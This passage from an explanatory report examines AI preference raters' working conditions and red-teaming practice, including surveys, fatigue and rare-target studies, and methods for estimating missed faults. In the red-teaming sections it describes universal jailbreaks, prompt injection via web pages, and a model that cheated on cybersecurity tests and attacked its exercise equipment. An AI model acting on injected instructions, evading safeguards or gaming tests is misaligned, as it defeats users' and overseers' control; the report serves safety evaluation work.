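A company can therefore make some unsettled questions easier to rate by asking raters whether the answer describes the uncertainty fairly. This doesn't work when raters have to choose between values, as when the safety researchers weighed novelty against practicality. The company then has to decide whose priorities should count, or record the disagreement.

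A company could find the cause of a set of mistakes by testing raters on items with known answers and changing one condition at a time. If the same raters improve when they get the source and more time, they lacked the means to check. If only raters with more expertise improve, the others lacked the knowledge. Items without known answers are harder to diagnose, but if well-informed experts still disagree after reading and discussing the same evidence, the question may have no settled answer.

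## How do time targets, pay and fatigue change the ratings?

Wen and colleagues set the three-minute limit for their reading evaluators. In commercial rating work, the vendor usually sets the limit, and outsiders learn about it mostly from workers. These workers can say how long they had for a task, but seldom whether their ratings were right. Experiments measure accuracy, but mostly on tasks other than rating a chatbot.

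### What US data workers report

AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes a survey of 160 US data workers, 15 of whom also gave interviews, between April and July 2025. AWU-CWA is a union that organises Google's contract workers, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. The two groups tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. People with grievances were probably more likely to answer, and the union was campaigning for better conditions. The percentages therefore describe the respondents, who included content writers and data aggregators as well as raters, and may not hold for the whole industry.

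Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent said they got paid for waiting.

Vendors often set an "average estimated time" for each task, and 69 per cent of respondents had to meet one. More than half of this group, or more than a third of all respondents, said the targets were often too short for them to complete the task accurately.

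AWU-CWA and TechEquity also write that 87 per cent of respondents regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training. This figure uses "regularly" loosely, since it counts everyone who did not answer "never", including the 37 per cent who said it happened at least once a month. Another 26 per cent said it happened several times a week and 20 per cent several times a day, so nearly half of respondents had this problem every week.

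Raters know whether they skipped a check because time ran out, but not how often the unchecked claim was false, and the survey didn't test them on it.

### When the extra minutes are unpaid

A time target affects raters most when it also caps their pay. A worker at the vendor Telus described having five minutes to review a video that could last three hours. Someone who took ten minutes would be paid for only five. At $14 an hour, the wage that other Telus workers reported, they would effectively earn $7 an hour.

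A former worker on Outlier said that on some projects a task expired after a maximum time, such as an hour, and the worker then earned nothing for it. On one red-teaming project, people had two hours to make the model fail and got no pay if it didn't. This gives a red-teamer who is running out of time a good reason to submit a doubtful failure.

Raters who miss their time targets can also lose their jobs. One contractor on Google projects recalled a manager warning, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". More than 60 per cent of respondents sometimes skipped or escalated tasks because the time target was too short, and a third did so frequently every week. Skipping makes sense for the rater, but the hard tasks then go to someone else, who probably has the same target.

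Companies also demand accuracy, but while raters can see the timer on every task, they may never find out why a rating lost points. According to Fraizer, GlobalLogic expected content moderators to be 97 per cent accurate but forbade them to ask each other too many questions. In the survey, 86 per cent of respondents said the standards for staying in good standing were somewhat or very unclear.

### Google's raters and Google's reply

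Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, a Bloomberg story republished by Fortune, reported that Google's contract raters earned as little as $14 an hour and had as little as three minutes to audit an answer. They judged answers on subjects from state laws to medicine doses without specific expertise.

Alba also obtained some of the instructions. Raters had to make sure that answers contained no inaccurate or misleading information, using "current knowledge or quick web search". When they judged helpfulness, they did not have to "perform a rigorous fact check". One example answer dated Michael Jackson's film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, and the guidelines described the mistake as minor. That is defensible for a question about who Jackson was, but quick checking is riskier for another example in the instructions, the right dose of the blood-pressure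 drug lisinopril.

Workers gave similar accounts two years later. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* summarises a September 2025 Guardian investigation of GlobalLogic's raters. One rater said she felt pressed to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. That month, HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025) reported that more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products had lost their jobs without warning in August, during a dispute over pay and conditions.

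Google told Bloomberg in 2023 that ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and that it had other ways to promote accuracy. It added that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation. It also denied one worker's claim that an automatic system flagged people for exceeding time targets. In 2025 it told the Guardian that ratings help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

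Even if Google uses these ratings only for measurement, hurried ratings can mislead the staff who choose between versions. The word "directly" in Google's statement also doesn't rule out an indirect effect, because in ordinary RLHF a rating affects the chatbot only through a reward model. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic workers also rewrote AI answers and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products, and Google's statement about ratings doesn't cover that work.

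Google's raters could once skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge. In late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who could judge the grammar of an answer about chemotherapy but not the drug doses would then still submit a score.

### Longer hours for less money in Kenya

Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya in December 2025. They recruited through a messaging channel run by a local data workers' collective, and one of the researchers works for Techworker Community Africa, so this sample has a similar weakness to the American one. Only 33 workers said they verified user preferences, the task closest to rating, while 120 said they labelled data and 67 said they moderated content. Many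 did several kinds of work.

About half of the people (65) worked between 40 and 60 hours a week. The most common pay band was $200 to $300 a month, when the national average was $540. Someone who earned $250 a month for 50-hour weeks would make about $1.15 an hour. Sixty people saw graphic content every day, and those who saw more of it didn't earn more.

Wilson and colleagues' survey shows that some people do this work for much longer each week than any laboratory experiment lasts. The survey asked about working conditions and collected no ratings, so it can't show whether tired workers judged worse.

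### Why careful work drifts towards the limit

Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) offers an explanation of how such conditions wear down safe work. It describes a space of possible ways to do a job, enclosed by three boundaries. Beyond the first, the work costs so much that the business fails. Beyond the second, the workload is more than people will accept. The third is the limit of acceptable performance, beyond which the work is no longer safe or good enough.

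Inside this space, workers keep making small changes to how they do things, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers push these changes towards lower cost, away from the first boundary, and workers push them towards less effort, away from the second. Both pressures move the work towards the third boundary, even if nobody decides to work badly.

Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. People responsible for loading, passengers, schedules and the crew had each saved time or money in their own part of the job, and none of them could see how much safety margin the others had used up. He argued that layers of protection can hide the drift, because breaking through one layer has no visible effect while the others hold.

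The same thing could happen with a rater who stops opening cited sources. The rater sees no problem on the screen and finishes tasks faster, so they skip the sources again. The rater may assume that a reviewer will catch mistakes, while the reviewer assumes that the rater opened the sources.

Rasmussen expected campaigns for careful work to help only while they continued, because the pressures on workers never stop. Adding a margin of safety may also fail, since people adapt to it. He thought it more promising to show workers where the boundary of safe work is and let them practise near it. If a rater approves an answer that contains a false claim, for example, they could be told soon afterwards which claim it was.

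Rasmussen based his model largely on accident investigations, which don't include workplaces where people resisted the same pressures. The model predicts the direction of drift but not its speed. It does help separate two causes that workers combine in their accounts. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' experiment spent about two minutes on a comparison when they could have taken twenty, so removing a deadline doesn't guarantee that people will use the extra time.

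### Minutes per claim

A timed comparison shows how strong the two pressures can be. Suppose a rater is given two 300-word answers. Reading them at 240 words a minute takes two and a half minutes, and the prompt and form take another half minute. Each answer makes six factual claims, and one of the twelve is false. Looking up a claim takes a minute. The task pays a flat $1.25, equal to five minutes' pay at $15 an hour.

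| Minutes spent | Claims checked | Chance of checking the false one | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 of 12 | 0% | $25.00 |
| 5 | 2 of 12 | 17% | $15.00 |
| 10 | 7 of 12 | 58% | $7.50 |
| 15 | 12 of 12 | 100% | $5.00 |

A rater who checks everything earns a fifth as much per hour as one who checks nothing. If the vendor paid $15 an hour for all the rater's time, the rater would lose no money by being thorough, but the vendor would pay $3.75 for a full check instead of $1.25.

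The third column assumes that raters pick claims at random. An experienced rater would start with the claims that matter most or look odd, and so would do better than 17 per cent in five minutes. This helps less with a persuasive mistake, which by definition doesn't look odd.

Five minutes is a realistic time for reading and scoring alone. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people read 60 pairs of 450-word stories and scored them on six qualities, with no medicine doses to look up. They took a median of 5.2 minutes a pair, and individual medians ranged from 1.8 to 7 minutes. The fastest median means reading 500 words a minute, even if scoring took no time. A company that rejected every fast rating would still lose some good ones. The researchers kept the data of one unusually quick annotator, a professional reader who worked at a steady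 pace and whose scores didn't distort the results.

### Time limits don't always hurt

Some experiments have found that time limits improve judgements. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, asked crowdworkers whether documents were relevant to a search topic and compared their answers with expert editors' judgements. Limiting the time raised the overall quality of the crowdworkers' answers, which was highest at 25 to 30 seconds per document.

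People can often judge relevance by skimming. *Hear Me Out* (2023) cites a study in which assessors spent about 10 seconds on 100 words and 25 seconds on 1,000. The second pace is 2,400 words a minute, ten times an ordinary reading speed. Someone who skims a page can tell that it is about blood thinners but will rarely notice that it gives the wrong dose. The finding probably applies to raters who judge whether an answer is on topic, and much less to those who check its facts.

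In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024), Lim, Larson and colleagues gave 30 crowdworkers an even quicker task, identifying dog breeds in 250 photographs shown for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds each. The limit had less effect as viewing time grew, and combining several people's answers preserved label quality even though some photographs were hard to judge in the time. Workers preferred the shorter limits. Combining answers would help less with fact-checking, because raters who have no time to open a source may all believe the same false claim.

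Lim and colleagues cite earlier psychology research in which students understood texts better under mild time pressure and worse under severe pressure. A generous time target might therefore help a rater concentrate. But the students were reading to understand, and a rater who fully understands an answer may still need another ten minutes to verify it.

Comparisons of fast and slow workers suggest the same thing but are weaker evidence. In *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments* (2016), everyone who judged 30 documents in under 500 seconds, or about 17 seconds each, was less than 80 per cent accurate. Among those who took between 500 and 1,800 seconds, accuracy ranged from 60 to 100 per cent, so taking longer did not guarantee accurate work. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) found lower accuracy at both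 extremes of time spent. Slower workers did better on some items and worse on others, perhaps because people also slow down when they are confused or distracted.

### Does higher pay buy better judgements?

Higher pay can attract better workers, keep them longer or make them try harder, and these effects are easy to confuse. In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts isolated the effect on effort in experiments on Amazon's crowdwork platform. People who earned more per task did more tasks, but their work was no more accurate.

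A bonus for performance has had better results. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, the study of rules and standards, tested 307 annotators on images. Those given both clear rules and extra pay were the most accurate, at 87.5 per cent. The two findings are consistent if money helps people who know how to improve. Someone sorting images by a clear rule can look at them again, but a rater who can't open a source can't check an answer against it.

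The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading task had little time and made many mistakes, even though they were offered a large bonus for correct verdicts. The study had no group without the bonus, so we can't tell whether the money reduced errors.

Flat payments can also be too high or too low because people work at different speeds. Lim and colleagues cite a study that set a flat rate from a trial run and paid 168 per cent more than the actual working time required. In another case, workers received 16 per cent less than the intended minimum wage. A rate that is fair on average can underpay the most careful people, who may be the first to leave or speed up. None of these experiments tested people who rate chatbots for a living, and an extra dollar may matter more to someone who depends on the work than to an occasional participant.

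### Attention over a long session

Research on long watches began with radar operators in the Second World War, who sometimes missed submarines after an hour or so at the screen. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about one in six during the first half hour and more than one in four after that.

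Watching a pointer is far duller than reading. Each new prompt brings a new subject, raters control the pace, and the text stays on the screen, so they can reread anything they missed. These differences should make the decline smaller. But raters may work for eight hours, and checking references in dozens of answers isn't very stimulating either.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators who marked the sentiment of texts in successive batches. On average, they gave the same label 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row in the training batch, and between 1.7 and 1.9 times in the sixth and seventh batches.

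The change looks small, but it can be turned into a probability. If a person repeats the previous label with a constant probability *p*, then:

average run length = 1 / (1 − *p*)

As the average run of identical labels grew from 1.45 to 1.8, the probability that an annotator repeated their last label (*p*) rose from 0.31 to 0.44. Agreement between annotators fell most steeply in the batches where runs of five or more identical labels became more common.

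Careless, automatic labelling would produce this pattern, but it could also arise if the later batches contained more texts of the same kind, or if the annotators had settled into firm but different habits. Only two of the three showed a consistent rise. For preference comparisons, the measure would detect a rater who always clicks the left-hand answer, because that leaves long runs, but if the order is random it would miss one who always picks the longer answer.

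Short sessions may not harm performance. Lim and colleagues found that performance stayed steady across 250 photographs in a study designed to take under 45 minutes. Nobody has a good estimate of how much fatigue lowers performance over a full working day. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) models annotators' fatigue using assumed values, because the researchers found no published ones for its effect on specific tasks. One of their examples lowers a person's performance by 2 per cent at each level of fatigue.

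### Missing what rarely appears

People are also more likely to miss things they rarely see. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one image in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. After many images without a tool, they gave up searching sooner.

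The same effect would make ratings somewhat overstate improvement in AI models, because raters miss a larger share of dangerous answers when those answers are rarer. Suppose raters mark 1,000 answers as safe or dangerous and miss faults at Wolfe's rates. If 100 of the answers are dangerous, they miss 16. If a better model produces only 10, they miss 3. Fewer dangerous answers get through, but the share that raters miss rises from 16% to 30%, and another rater with the same expectations is less likely to catch each one that remains.

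The numbers shouldn't be applied to text, because a dangerous instruction isn't hidden behind other objects as it could be in a picture, and a reader goes through a short answer from beginning to end. Preference comparisons are also less susceptible to the effect, because most pairs have a better answer and the rater isn't waiting for a rare event. The effect should matter most to people who screen for safety problems and to reviewers who mostly see acceptable work.

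*The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments* comes closest to testing the rare-target effect with text, since it varied the share of relevant documents and their order. When relevant and irrelevant documents were about equally common, accuracy stayed above 60 per cent in every order. People did best when the relevant ones came first. But the differences in accuracy and in the share of relevant documents found weren't statistically significant, so the experiment neither confirms nor rules out the effect in reading. Relevant documents were also more common than dangerous answers from a well-trained chatbot would be.

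### Mood and stress as a shared bias

Besides making raters careless, stress might push their ratings in one direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, published in July 2026 and revised that September, proposes that raters under prolonged stress may come to favour answers that comfort the user immediately, agree without conditions and delay practical advice. The stress could come from other work, such as moderating violent content, or from distressing prompts in the comparisons they rate.

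The paper expresses the effect on the ratings as a product:

shift in the share preferring an answer = share of ratings given under strain × change in preference under strain

If 20 per cent of ratings come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, that answer's overall share rises by 3 points, for example from 50 to 53 per cent. The reward model then gives the comforting answer a small advantage of about 0.12, and this advantage may recur across every prompt about grief or loneliness. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions makes the 53 per cent estimate more precise but doesn't bring it back to 50.

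Checking whether raters agree could miss the effects of working conditions, because people who share a vendor, a schedule and repeated exposure to disturbing prompts may all shift their ratings in the same direction. In the paper's illustrative example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group correlate at 0.1. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters, and according to the paper, the size of the whole effect is unknown.

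The paper proposes an audit that outsiders could run on a finished model, using 200 prompts on trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions. They would measure features such as how early the answer comforts the user and how much reassurance comes before any advice. A strong comforting pattern only on the distressing prompts would fit the hypothesis, but it would also fit a company's choice to make its chatbot warm in a crisis. The paper says the audit cannot establish the cause.

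The most direct prediction is that raters prefer unconditionally comforting responses more strongly as they see more distressing content. Testing this requires each rater's task history, which only companies and vendors hold. Even if the preference grew over time, it could have other causes, such as a change in the prompts or guidelines. A company could rule these out by assigning some raters to distressing work at random, but that would raise ethical problems.

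Time pressure could produce a shared bias more simply, without any change in mood. If a thousand raters have three minutes each and fall back on length and confident tone, their errors will favor long, confident answers.

### The experiment nobody has published

Searches up to December 2026 found no study linking paid raters' real deadlines to measured errors in their ratings. The worker surveys record deadlines but not errors. Wen and colleagues recorded errors, but only under a single deadline. The studies that varied the time used relevance judgements or photographs.

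A vendor could fill this gap with data it largely has already. It would plant false claims in some ordinary comparisons, give raters five minutes for half of those comparisons and fifteen for the other half at the same hourly pay, and count how many false claims they approved in each half. If raters missed 40 per cent of the false claims in five minutes and 30 per cent in fifteen, then by a standard calculation about 350 judgements in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Those 700 judgements would take about 117 hours and cost about $1,750 in wages at $15 an hour. The real cost would be higher, because judgements by the same person aren't independent, so more would be needed, and because somebody has to write the false claims.

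Recording the hour of the shift for each judgement would measure the effect of fatigue in the same experiment. Varying how many comparisons contain a false claim would measure the effect of rare targets, but would need far more judgements. If one comparison in a hundred contains a false claim, a rater has to complete 35,000 comparisons to see 350 false claims.

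## What do red-teamers do, and what can they miss?

Red-teamers have to find bad outputs themselves, whereas raters judge outputs that someone else has chosen. Raters finish when they reach the end of the batch, but red-teamers can always try another prompt, so in practice they stop when time or money runs out.

### One search, step by step

Suppose a company asks a red-teamer to test a chatbot that many teenagers use.

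| Step | What the red-teamer does | How a fault can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a harm | Decides to test advice about dieting | The serious fault is in a subject nobody chose |
| Imagine who would seek it | Pictures a 15-year-old with an eating disorder who never mentions it | The red-teamer pictures only people who describe their problem openly |
| Hold the conversation | Asks about meals over several turns | The red-teamer stops one turn too early |
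| Judge the result | Decides whether the suggested diet is dangerous | The red-teamer doesn't know how much a teenager needs to eat |
| Write it up | Records the conversation, the type of harm, its severity and the reasons | The developers can't reproduce the fault from the report |

A rater's job usually begins at the fourth step. Each new task on the screen prompts a rater to start on the decision ladder, but nothing similar alerts a red-teamer to a harm nobody has thought of.

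Red-teamers can also miss faults by chance, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If a prompt gets a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, a red-teamer who tries it 100 times has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing that answer. If users later send the same prompt 10,000 times, they will get the dangerous answer about ten times.

A red-teamer who finds nothing can't tell whether the model is safe or they searched in the wrong place. After repeated failures, people may also give up sooner, as Wolfe's volunteers did when targets were rare.

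### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) gives an unusually full account of red-teaming at Anthropic. The researchers hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attempts to get chatbots to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, or $15 to $19 an hour if they completed ten in an hour.

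The crowdworkers chose their own topics, and nobody gave them a definition of "harmful". After each message they saw two replies, which doubled their chances of seeing a bad one, and they picked the more harmful reply. Their choices gave Anthropic comparisons for training a reward model on harmlessness. At the end of each conversation, they scored their own success from 0 to 4.

By their own scores, the crowdworkers succeeded in about 35 per cent of attempts. The models were far weaker than today's, so that figure is only of historical interest, but it is still hard to decide what counts as a success. Three reviewers later scored 1,000 of the conversations on the same scale. Agreement among the reviewers and the crowdworker was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scores to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the crowdworker's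 score. Besides disagreeing about what is harmful, people may judge their own attempts differently from other people's.

The number of attempts also overstates how much of the model the crowdworkers tested. About 50 people made roughly 80 per cent of the attempts. Some reused one sentence and changed a word or two each time, which is a quick way to earn money when pay depends on the number of tasks. The researchers had trained the models partly on computer code but saw no attempts to get harmful code from them. Anthropic's staff also tested the models informally and found types of successful attack missing from the dataset.

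Some attempts asked for instructions about weapons or drugs. Ganguli and colleagues didn't know whether the crowdworkers had the expertise to judge the answers. A crowdworker without that expertise could record a success because the instructions looked alarming, even if they wouldn't work.

The hardest of the four types of model to attack generated 16 replies and kept those that a reward model scored as least harmful. It often avoided harmful replies by evading the question. A company that counted only harmful replies would have ranked this model first, even if it also evaded reasonable requests.

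### Who tests, for how long and with what access

Laboratories now also use specialists. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how OpenAI matches outside testers to a product. For the chatbot model GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, experience with disinformation and bias mattered more.

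The company also has to decide which version to test. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but the findings may be out of date by release. Testing the released product shows how well the safeguards protect users, but by then users already have it.

Some testers get a fixed list of harms and a form for reporting them, while others may explore freely. Either approach can produce unexpected findings. During tests of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, red-teamers found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice. OpenAI's staff then have to decide whether each reported example breaks an existing policy or whether they need a new one.

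Companies publish some details of this testing in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and safety. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), four private red-teaming organisations got access on 3 June 2026, 36 days before OpenAI published the card. They looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get round a model's safeguards for many forbidden requests. OpenAI let them see its safety monitor's reasoning and the labels its filters gave each message. Real attackers can't see this information, so the testers could find weak points faster.

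OpenAI says it dealt with everything the four organisations found before launch. But its account of their work leaves out how many people took part and how many hours they spent, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the month-long search was.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the same safeguards in several rounds. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. If the fixes were leaving fewer jailbreaks to find, each round should take longer than the last. A company could show whether this is happening by publishing the hours of testing per new jailbreak.

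Early customers also test models. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing a model in April, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). People using a model for real work can notice faults that a specialist wouldn't look for, but they have little reason to try to break it.

### How the choice of people and harms leaves gaps

Testers more easily think of harms they have encountered or studied. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) compares red-teaming with the early years of social media, when platforms that relied on their own employees to judge content often underestimated the harms faced by women and minorities. An AI company's staff may likewise understand the model well but know little about the languages, laws or history of the places where people will use it.

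Volunteers can widen the range of testers beyond the people a company would normally recruit. In 2023, more than 2,000 people, including novices and children, tested large chatbots at DEF CON, a hacking conference. A conference session can't replace a month of specialist testing, however.

A list of harms limits testing much as a narrow team does. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI employees generally make the first decisions about what to test, and outside experts then refine or extend the list. This is sensible when time is short, since employees know which abilities are new, but a harm missing from the list may go untested unless an outsider raises it.

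The four organisations testing GPT-5.6 mainly looked for ways a malicious user could defeat the safeguards. A model can also do harm without a malicious user, for example by breaking rules to finish a task. OpenAI had other evaluators looking for this. In July the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, tried to cheat in 12 per cent of samples in its cybersecurity tests.

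OpenAI built a more specific test only after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, in which very difficult hacking exercises played a central part. The test, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), checks whether a model stuck on an exercise attacks the equipment running the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest effort setting, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. OpenAI chose the hardest exercises and switched off its usual safeguards, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. Still, red-teamers who spent a month looking for jailbreaks would be unlikely to find this fault.

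Secrecy makes gaps in red-teaming harder for outsiders to notice. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) says that non-disclosure agreements often hide how companies carry out the work. Companies have a good reason to withhold a working attack, because publishing it could help criminals. That reason is weaker for the list of harms tested, the testers' backgrounds and the hours spent, and publishing these details would let other experts point out what is missing.

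### Estimating the faults that nobody found

A report of 50 faults doesn't show whether the model had 55 or 500. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then catching more and seeing how many have marks. This method, called capture-recapture, can also be used to estimate the total number of faults from the overlap between two red teams' findings.

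Suppose two teams test the same model. Each finds 36 faults, and 18 of these appear on both lists, so together they have found 54 different faults. The standard estimate is:

total faults = (faults found by team A × faults found by team B) / faults found by both

This gives an estimate of 36 × 36 / 18 = 72 faults in total. Team B found half of the faults that team A found, so the formula assumes that it found half of all the faults. Together the teams found 54 different faults, so on this estimate they missed 18.

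The estimate can be far too low if some faults are much harder to find than others. Suppose the model has 200 faults. Twenty are easy to find, and each team has a 90 per cent chance of finding any one of them. The other 180 are hard, and the chance is 10 per cent. On average, each team finds 18 easy faults and 18 hard ones, and the two lists share about 16 easy faults and 2 hard ones. The lists are the same length as before and have the same overlap, but the teams have missed 146 faults instead of 18.

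The formula fails here because it assumes that all faults are equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. If the teams learnt the same techniques, they will tend to find the same faults, which again makes the estimate too low. If one team tests biology and the other cybersecurity, they will find few faults in common and the estimate will be too high.

Fixing faults during testing can also raise the estimate. If a developer fixes a fault as soon as team A reports it, team B can't find it, so the teams' findings overlap less. OpenAI fixed faults in GPT-5.6's safeguards while the outside organisations were still testing. Somebody also has to decide whether two different prompts reveal one fault or two.

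A developer could avoid some of these problems by giving both teams an unchanging copy of the model and the same harms to test. The estimate would then be a useful rough minimum, since the remaining errors would mostly make it too low. OpenAI's account of the four organisations omits how many faults each one found and how many they shared, so outsiders can't calculate even a rough minimum.

### Distress among red-teamers

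Red-teamers have to read and write disturbing material to test for some harms. In the summer of 2023, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 content workers for *AURA*, including nine red-teamers, and interviewed 22, including seven who did red-teaming. One red-teamer had to study white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers used language. Some felt worse about themselves as they got better at making a model produce harmful output.

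Red-teamers typically spent 15 hours a week on such content, while most of the 67 workers surveyed spent 30 to 40. Across the whole group, average sleep quality was between "fair" and "good", and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare. Those who worked longer without a break tended to sleep worse (a correlation of 0.43). This doesn't prove that the work caused the poor sleep. Four of the nine red-teamers also moderated content and labelled data, so the survey can't isolate the effects of red-teaming.

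Everyone surveyed had access to professional support such as therapy, but only five of the nine red-teamers used it. One interviewee found it reassuring to work from a list of prompts because someone else had come up with them.

Fifteen people who reviewed conversations for Anthropic's 2022 project reported little distress in 49 optional questionnaires. On a scale from 0 to 4, they gave an average of 0.31 for feeling upset and 1.73 for feeling attentive, and some called the work fun. They were paid by the hour and could skip disturbing conversations and talk to one another and to the researchers. These protections may have helped, but people who disliked the work may also have been less likely to answer.

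Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that playing a malicious person carries risks that reading harmful content does not. They compare red-teamers with actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators. They also cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual woman. Participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. Those who communicated with her only by text reacted less strongly.

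This is a reason to expect strain in red-teamers, but it doesn't measure that strain. A volunteer who gives shocks once in a laboratory is in a different position from a professional who chose the work, understands its protective purpose and does it every week. Experience could make the role easier, or the strain could build up.

### Warnings and the range of harms tested

Warnings let people decide whether to take on disturbing work, but task designers have no shared standard for giving them. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design such tasks for crowdworkers. These designers relied on their own sense of what would upset someone, and many thought warnings lowered data quality. In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2025) held design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three platform representatives. The workers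 wanted specific warnings, while designers often feared that details would put people off.

People who leave after a warning about a harm may include some who have experienced it and might have been the best at recognising it. One red-teamer interviewed for *AURA* wanted a varied team, but warned that repeatedly seeing insults about one's own group could have a lasting effect.

Letting red-teamers avoid topics can leave gaps as well. Anthropic told its crowdworkers to stay within their own tolerance for risk. In the sample that reviewers sorted by topic, attempts about child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common. The crowdworkers may have avoided these subjects or not thought of them. Companies should offer this choice, but they can also count the attempts on each topic and give neglected topics to trained volunteers with better support.

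### Does distress make the testing worse?

The studies above contain evidence from small groups that some red-teamers suffer distress, but none measured whether distressed red-teamers miss more faults. One *AURA* interviewee said that becoming hardened to harmful content can cloud a person's judgement. Ahmad and colleagues write that exposure to such content can reduce productivity, but they give no data.

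Distress could lead a red-teamer to end conversations early, avoid a subject or stop noticing that an answer is shocking. It could also make them search harder because the danger seems more real.

To test whether working on disturbing topics affects how many faults red-teamers find, a company could plant known faults in a practice model. It could then compare the number found by red-teamers who had spent a week on disturbing topics with the number found by colleagues who had spent the week on neutral ones. Protecting workers from harm is reason enough to offer them support, whatever the result.

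### What automated testing has taken over

Programs now do much of the repetitive attacking. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-Red sends a model a prompt and uses the reply to adjust its next attempt. It is particularly good at prompt injection, hiding instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page, so that the model follows them instead of the user's.

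OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The best attack it found succeeded on 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The AI Security Institute still found other universal jailbreaks.

Programs can also estimate how common a known type of fault will be. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, replaced the last reply with one from GPT-5.6 Sol, and used software to label the results. OpenAI estimated that 8.6 replies in 100,000 would break its harassment policy. A person would need to read about 8,000 replies in ordinary conversations to have an even chance of seeing one. The estimate depends on the software's labels, and is little help in predicting a rare attack that nobody used in the past conversations.

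Faults that people find can become automatic tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI gave GPT-4 red-teamers' prompts as examples and had it write many more. A classifier then checked whether the system refused these prompts or safely rewrote them. Developers can repeat such tests on every new version with little effort, but the tests mostly cover variations on harms that someone has already noticed.

A high score against a company's own attacker can be misleading too. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to resist GPT-Red, and Astra withstood 99.79 per cent of GPT-Red's attacks through outside content. On a set of 1,810 attacks from another company, Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5 per cent. If each attempt independently had GPT-Red's 0.21 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be about 3 per cent. The comparison is rough because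 the two tests used different tasks, but it suggests that OpenAI would have overestimated Astra's resistance if it had relied on GPT-Red alone.

People still decide which harms matter, notice behaviour that no test covers and settle what the policy should be. OpenAI also uses prompts from human red-teamers in its hardest safety tests. Judging the answers is becoming harder, and Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models improve, people will need more specialised knowledge to tell how dangerous an output is. A program can collect thousands of answers about a toxin, but if its classifier can't identify which would work, the company still needs a toxicologist to read them.

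## Do checks on raters' work catch the errors?

Labelling vendors check raters' work in several ways, and each can detect some errors. But raters who know how a vendor checks their work may start trying to pass the check instead of doing the task well. The table covers the most common checks. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of the field, lists many others, including personality tests and referrals.

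| Check | Error it can detect | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
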